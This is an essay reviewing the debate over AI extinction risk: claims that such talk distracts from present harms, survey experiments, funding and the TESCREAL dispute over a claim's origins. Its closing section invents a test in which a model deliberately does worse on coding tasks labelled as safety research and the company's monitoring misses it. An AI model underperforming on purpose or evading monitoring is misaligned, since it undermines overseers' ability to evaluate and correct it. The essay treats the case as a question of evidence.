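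Their alternative includes assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, research on whether chatbots mislead voters, and journalism about data centres and the workers who train AI. They also want "robust guardrails" for an uncertain future. All of this assumes that AI will continue to exist and that law can restrain it. McQuillan expects little from regulation and wants assemblies of workers and residents to be able to stop AI altogether.

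Mittelstadt and Wachter also want regulation. In *No need to wait for the future* (2023), they responded to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by saying that the danger of AI was already here. Later that year the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he would not "rush to regulate" a technology that nobody yet understood. In Oxford University's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Mittelstadt called this view of what is known "overly bleak" and criticised the reluctance to act. By October 2026 companies were warning about their own products, and Mittelstadt and Wachter took those warnings as grounds for demanding more of the companies, which people can do whether or not they believe the warnings.

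The artist and researcher Dejan Grba is closer to McQuillan in tone and cites him several times. His *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) traces speculation about AI through science fiction, quasi-religious hopes and the field of existential risk studies. Stuart Russell fears that engineers will entrust critical tasks to powerful systems they cannot control. One of Grba's better points is that Russell overlooks the important tasks institutions already hand to flawed systems. Grba also notes that Bostrom's early definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, so a peaceful, sustainable society that stopped inventing things would count as an existential catastrophe alongside nuclear war.

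Grba is less careful with the extinction argument itself. He sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose", but this does not address Bostrom's claim that a machine would seek power as a means to whatever purpose it already had. He also suggests that computer scientists' taste for science fiction may be a sign of emotional immaturity, which has no bearing on whether they are right. Though scornful, he acknowledges that existential risk studies are not monolithic. He says he wants a sounder way to appraise speculation about AI, whereas McQuillan wants people to abandon the technology.

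### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Most of these critics believe that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and McQuillan's "smokescreen" is one version of this charge. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in Nature that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics repeated the charge in September 2026, after new warnings from inside the industry. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that offering people a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and "AI war machines". On the same day Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, added that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

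In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether extinction talk distracts people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

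Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

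If the critics are right, reading about extinction should make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table gives the difference in ratings between the group that read about existential risk and the control group. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and a dash marks a rating for which Hoes and Gilardi report no effect from that experiment.

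| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made extinction seem more possible, but they did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harm, and in February they increased it slightly. In every group of the June experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

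The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in May, when participants who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. After correction the P value was 0.051, too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that ground alone. A better reason to doubt it is that the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The coefficient and P value from June imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. The title's "do not distract" is still a little stronger than the paper's finding, which is that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

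The design also leaves out much of what critics mean by distraction. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas critics have in mind years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give all of them the highest rating, but a newspaper editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it.

### Money and legislative time

Budgets and parliamentary time are limited in the same way. Suppose a foundation has €10 million for work on AI, and its director moves half of it from research on welfare algorithms to research on superintelligence. Researchers studying welfare algorithms would lose €5 million even if a survey found the public just as worried about those algorithms as before. Funders and legislators listen to advisers, lobbyists and one another as well as to voters. Public concern and funding can therefore change independently,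 so an experiment on readers cannot show where the money goes.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider these wider effects. Most of the authors are philosophers at European universities, but Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and has an obvious stake in the answer. They reconstruct the distraction argument like this:

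1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing that harm.

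The argument is valid, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute its premises. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominate policy discussions, as they have in other industries, but tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down risks. They dispute the second premise by arguing that attention to one danger can increase attention to others, citing search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, but accept that there are some real trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

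Their answers are strongest on causation, which critics tend to assume, and weaker on what companies say. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer debate towards future risks, but by late 2026 companies' warnings about their own products were prominent enough for Mittelstadt and Wachter to base an argument on them. A critic also doesn't need all four effects in the first premise, because any one of them could cause some diversion.

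The figures on funding are limited. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, an American funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, a number that comes from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including its present harms. These figures do not show which cause has more money, because the first counts grants and the second is a promise without a timetable. Even if AI safety received more, that would not prove it took money from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, so it might otherwise have spent the money on global health measures such as mosquito nets rather than on audits of welfare algorithms.

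Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that research on existential risk crowds out work on more immediate risks within AI companies. They base this on Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements in late August 2025, which show whom the companies wanted to hire that week but not how they divided their budgets. They give a more specific example of political influence. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the fellowship gave Katz access to a senator, but to show that it diverted attention from more immediate risks, they would need to know what Katz advised and what the senators would otherwise have discussed.

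Both sides cite the same Californian bill, which would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. Bareis and colleagues treat it as a sign that fear of extinction has begun to shape policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it and signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. The veto is good evidence that fear of extinction did not displace present harms from California's laws, but it isn't evidence of how legislators divided their time, because a bill that fails can take up as many hearings as one that passes.

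Europe's own record is similar. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about a "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The EU adopted its AI Act the following year, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the law as informed by critical scholarship and focused on present harms. Von der Leyen's speech evidently did not push those harms out of the law. To find out whether it reduced the time spent on them, researchers would have to count the hours that officials and members of parliament spent on extinction risk and on present harms, and estimate how they would have spent those hours otherwise.

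## Does the origin of a risk claim count against it?

Many critics examine who first argued that AI might destroy humanity, what else those people believed and who pays their successors, rather than the effects of talk about extinction. Much of this work has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous if a claim's origin never counts against it. But if origin counts for a great deal, critics can dismiss a warning without studying AI.

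### Values, standpoints and the public

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the American philosopher Richard Rudner, gives one reason to consider social context when judging a claim. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

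Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. But scientists make judgements before they have a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed a study of the pollutant dioxin in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy could let people be poisoned. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence is enough, but that nobody may treat a wish that dioxin were harmless as evidence that it is.

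The argument from inductive risk supports McQuillan's position on welfare models. A false accusation can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, while a missed overpayment costs the state little, so a welfare office should demand strong evidence before it acts on a model's score.

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the theorist of science Donna Haraway argued that everyone sees from somewhere, which affects what they notice. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick". The patient whose record listed her pet's drugs could spot an error that the database's designers had missed. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some critics explain AI safety in the same way, saying that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in any other way. This may explain why rich people talk more about superintelligence than about benefit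 scores, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is. Engineers at AI companies also have a standpoint, from which they see some failures before anyone else does.

McQuillan also draws on post-normal science, an idea that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993). It applies when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted the people affected to join the experts in judging the evidence. Residents near a chemical plant, for instance, may know that it vents gas at night, after the inspectors have left.

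Extinction risk from AI fits that description about as well as anything could, and it affects everyone. McQuillan therefore has good grounds to object if companies and their chosen advisers assess the danger among themselves, but this gives him no reason to leave it off the agenda. If anything, his own source suggests that the people's councils should consider it.

### How far to trust a warning

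Most people cannot inspect an AI system themselves, so they rely on the testimony of those who can, and a person's interests affect how far their testimony can be trusted.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 possible dangers look equally likely in advance and 20 of them are real. Each has a prior probability of 2 per cent, which is its chance of being real before anyone warns of it. An expert warns of 60 per cent of the real dangers (12) and 20 per cent of the others (196). Of her 208 warnings, 12 are correct, so a danger she warns about has about a 6 per cent chance of being real. She is three times as likely to warn of a danger if it is real, and her warning roughly triples the probability that it is.

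The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of warner. All the figures are invented.

| The warner | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 60% | 20% | about 6% |
| Gains by warning, and leans that way | 60% | 40% | about 3% |
| Would warn either way | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| Warns less often when the danger is real | 20% | 60% | about 0.7% |
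| Pays a price for warning | 30% | 3% | about 17% |

If a critic shows that the expert would have warned whether or not there was a danger, the probability returns to its starting value of 2 per cent. Exposing an interest therefore removes support for a claim but does not refute it. To lower the probability below 2 per cent, the critic would have to show that the expert is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and hardly anyone has such a record.

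The number of experts who warn of a risk matters less than whether they reached their views separately. If two experts like the one in the first row both warn, the probability rises to about 16 per cent if they judged independently, but stays at about 6 per cent if one repeats the other. Social research on AI safety can help by showing when people who sign a warning have read the same books and taken the same grants, because a hundred such signatures are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

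People's conduct is also evidence of whether they believe their own warnings. Salon (2024) asks why people who say AI could kill everyone have funded, and in some cases founded, the companies racing to build it. They may not believe what they say, or they may sincerely believe it but expect somebody else to build it anyway and think themselves more careful. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects the suspicion that Elon Musk's warnings are a sales tactic because, two years before critics accused him of this, he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial. The donation is weak evidence, since a man as rich as Musk could spend that much on his reputation.

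### The TESCREAL dispute

Arguments differ from testimony because a reader can examine their premises. Whether a machine with almost any goal will do better at reaching it by staying switched on does not depend on whether a billionaire, a trade union or nobody paid the person who raised the point. Funding may explain why an argument was published, but it cannot make a valid inference invalid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the general point in his essay *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), writing of technical disputes that "if technical arguments exist, they get priority" over the flawed motives of the people involved.

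Critics and defenders of AI safety have fought over this most fiercely under the label TESCREAL. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, coined it for a group of overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings by technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to posthuman minds and the settlement of space
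- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- rationalism, here a community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism and longtermism

Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics and hold them responsible for the pursuit of AGI. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* reports that some critics conclude the movements' influence undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of research on aligning AI with human aims. That ancestry could damage the research's moral legitimacy without affecting its intellectual legitimacy.

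Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres "spend page after page on grievance archaeology", looking for links between TESCREAL and discredited ideas such as racism and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He also accuses them of cutting short a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton and so omitting his statement that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks how likely advanced AI is in the next century and how dangerous it would be, and objects that "Torres' critiques of TESCREALism don't help us answer them". Neither critic uses the term "genetic fallacy", but Brennan's objection is closer to it because it concerns relevance, while Häggström's is largely about fairness and wasted effort.

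Brennan and Häggström both grant that the label describes something real. Brennan finds it useful for explaining what Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they agree that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the ideas as if they accepted the rest. Häggström admits that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed a statement about extinction risk and kept racing.

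One of the critics' several replies is that Torres's history is partly about trust. According to Häggström, Torres expects people who now want to slow AI down to rejoin the race once they think they have solved alignment. This is a prediction about how a movement will behave, and the movement's past is good evidence for it. That should matter to anyone choosing political allies, even though it has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

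Tracing a risk claim's origin can also clarify its terms. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* points out that the standard definition of existential risk depends on TESCREAL ideas. For example, Grba criticizes Bostrom's early definition, under which a peaceful society that stopped inventing things would count as a catastrophe. A reader can reject the ideal of continued technological progress behind that definition and still ask whether AI will kill people.

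Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on who founded the field. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports their view that nobody can build a system with "undefined" applications to be safe. They want researchers to make systems with a well-defined scope. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can list everything that a general-purpose machine might do. Their claim is open to testing and rebuttal, and someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction could readily accept it.

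In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres criticizes both the source of an argument and its content. Replying to Avital Balwit, a researcher at an institute that Nick Bostrom ran, Torres remarks that she is "defending her boss' views" and then goes through her article, adding corrections. Balwit's job is a reason to read the article carefully, but only the corrections could show that it is wrong.

### When an origin does count

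Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the most useful account of when such reasoning is sound. A belief's origin can support it. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat in daylight, the way she formed her belief is a good reason to think it true. Bad origins are much less informative. A Magic 8-Ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one doesn't show that it is false. A critic could infer that only if the source were wrong more often than right, like the perverse expert in the table.

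On Klement's account, the origins of a belief matter most when someone has already used them as evidence for it. People often argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many hold it. For example, many leading AI researchers fear extinction, and the best explanation may be that they have seen something alarming. Critics commit no fallacy if they answer that the fear comes from science fiction, shared grants or a longing to be important, but their explanation has to be better, not just possible. Money is a poor explanation for the fears of Hinton, who left Google before he gave his warnings, and of a mathematician in Gothenburg. A shared worldview might explain their fears better.

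Critics who want to go further need a debunking argument. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out its form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). Applied to AI safety, it would run:

1. People fear extinction by AI because they belong to TESCREAL circles.
2. Members of those circles would fear it whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. So their fear is no evidence of danger.

The problem is in step 2. These circles worried about AI long before it could do much, so they were not reacting to the behaviour of existing systems. But they gave arguments, and if the arguments are good, people who followed them were responding to reasons. A critic therefore has to show that the arguments are bad before she can say that people believe the conclusions regardless of whether they are true, and by then she has made most of her case without the history.

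Knowing where a claim came from can still help a critic decide what to check. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people discover an idea and how they justify it, and concludes that criticizing an idea by its origin helps inquiry even when the criticism is fallacious. An account of how someone came to a belief can reveal which problems they thought important and which traditions they worked in. A critic who knows that a forecast came from a small group of friends has good reason to check what they all took for granted.

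Reichenbach's distinction also protects people from having their ideas dismissed because of who they are. Ward cites another philosopher, Ronald Giere, who suggested that part of its point in 1938 was to deny that a scientist's being Jewish affected whether his hypothesis was valid. Critics of AI safety who speak for marginalised people have reason to keep the distinction, since powerful people have used origins against outsiders more often than outsiders have used them against the powerful.

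### Applying the same tests to the sceptics

The argument from inductive risk, which supports caution about welfare scores, also supports taking extinction seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows Douglas's comparison between an emergency room, which treats many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid missing real ones, and a court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks AI should be treated like the emergency room case. He suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

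This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but a weaker one for any particular remedy, because remedies have drawbacks too. If governments gave a few companies a monopoly on advanced AI for the sake of safety and the danger turned out to be imaginary, people might live with that concentration of power for decades. A full account of inductive risk has to include that mistake too.

Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But that answer relies on expert opinion, so critics may fairly ask how the experts arrived at their numbers. Price accepts this in principle, since he wants institutions to filter out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their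 advice.

His main example concerns an organisation that gained by playing down danger. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* because cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, the seals failed and seven people died. NASA's interest in keeping to its schedule meant that its confidence deserved very little trust, but the danger came from the effect of cold on the seals.

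AI companies have reasons to deny danger, since frightened governments may regulate them, and reasons to advertise it, since dangerous technology sounds powerful. If the desire for profit explains both warnings and reassurances, it is not a reason to believe one over the other. Grba attributes AI researchers' long habit of bold predictions partly to their worldviews and to opportunism, and his explanation applies to optimistic predictions as well as pessimistic ones.

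Speakers on both sides also explain their opponents' beliefs instead of answering them, though perhaps less often than the bitterness of the debate suggests. *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, analyses guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It lists 101 optimistic chains of reasoning about existential risk, some of which may appear more than once. Four of these explain the fear of AI, two by fiction or culture, one by men's anxiety about losing status and one by its likeness to religion. Of the 115 pessimistic chains, six attribute the lack of caution to complacency and denial. That is about one in 20 on each side. When optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, about two-thirds of their basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned values. The sample is one long-running podcast with many technologists among its guests, so it is a poor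 guide to how often critical scholars do this in print.

Häggström himself explains the critics' views by their origins, in what he calls the most speculative part of his essay. He suggests that critics have mocked science fiction so often that they have come to believe their own jokes, that people used to thinking about privilege struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally, and that longtermist talk of distant generations has put them off. He first argues that the danger is real, but he also infers that the critics have no strong arguments, because they would surely have used them. Swoboda and colleagues offer some support for this, having found hardly any scholarly work that systematically makes the case against existential risk, but the critics could still be right even if they have argued poorly.

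### A company's report on its own model

An invented example shows that the evidence for a risk claim is separate from the interests of whoever makes it. Suppose an AI company publishes a test of its own model. Its researchers write 200 pairs of equally hard coding tasks. They describe one task in each pair as safety research and the other as work on making AI more capable. The model completes 60 of the safety tasks and 90 of the others, so it seems to do worse work when the stated purpose is safety.

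The company has an interest in how this result looks, because publishing it makes the company seem candid and a model with apparent scruples may impress customers. If the company also admits that its monitoring missed the problem, that admission is easier to believe because it is embarrassing. But the company chose which experiments to publish. All of this affects how far a reader should trust the figures.

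How much the figures show depends on the design of the experiment. If the paired tasks are equally hard, difficulty cannot explain the gap, so a sceptic should ask how the researchers matched them and what else could cause the gap. Some safety research involves building deceptive systems to study them, and a model trained to avoid harmful requests might do such work badly because of that training alone. The gap would then be weak evidence that the model was pursuing its own aim against its makers, and it would be equally weak if a university had published it. Outsiders could repeat the test if the company had released the model. To check a claim about how the gap developed during training, they would need earlier versions, which only the company could provide.
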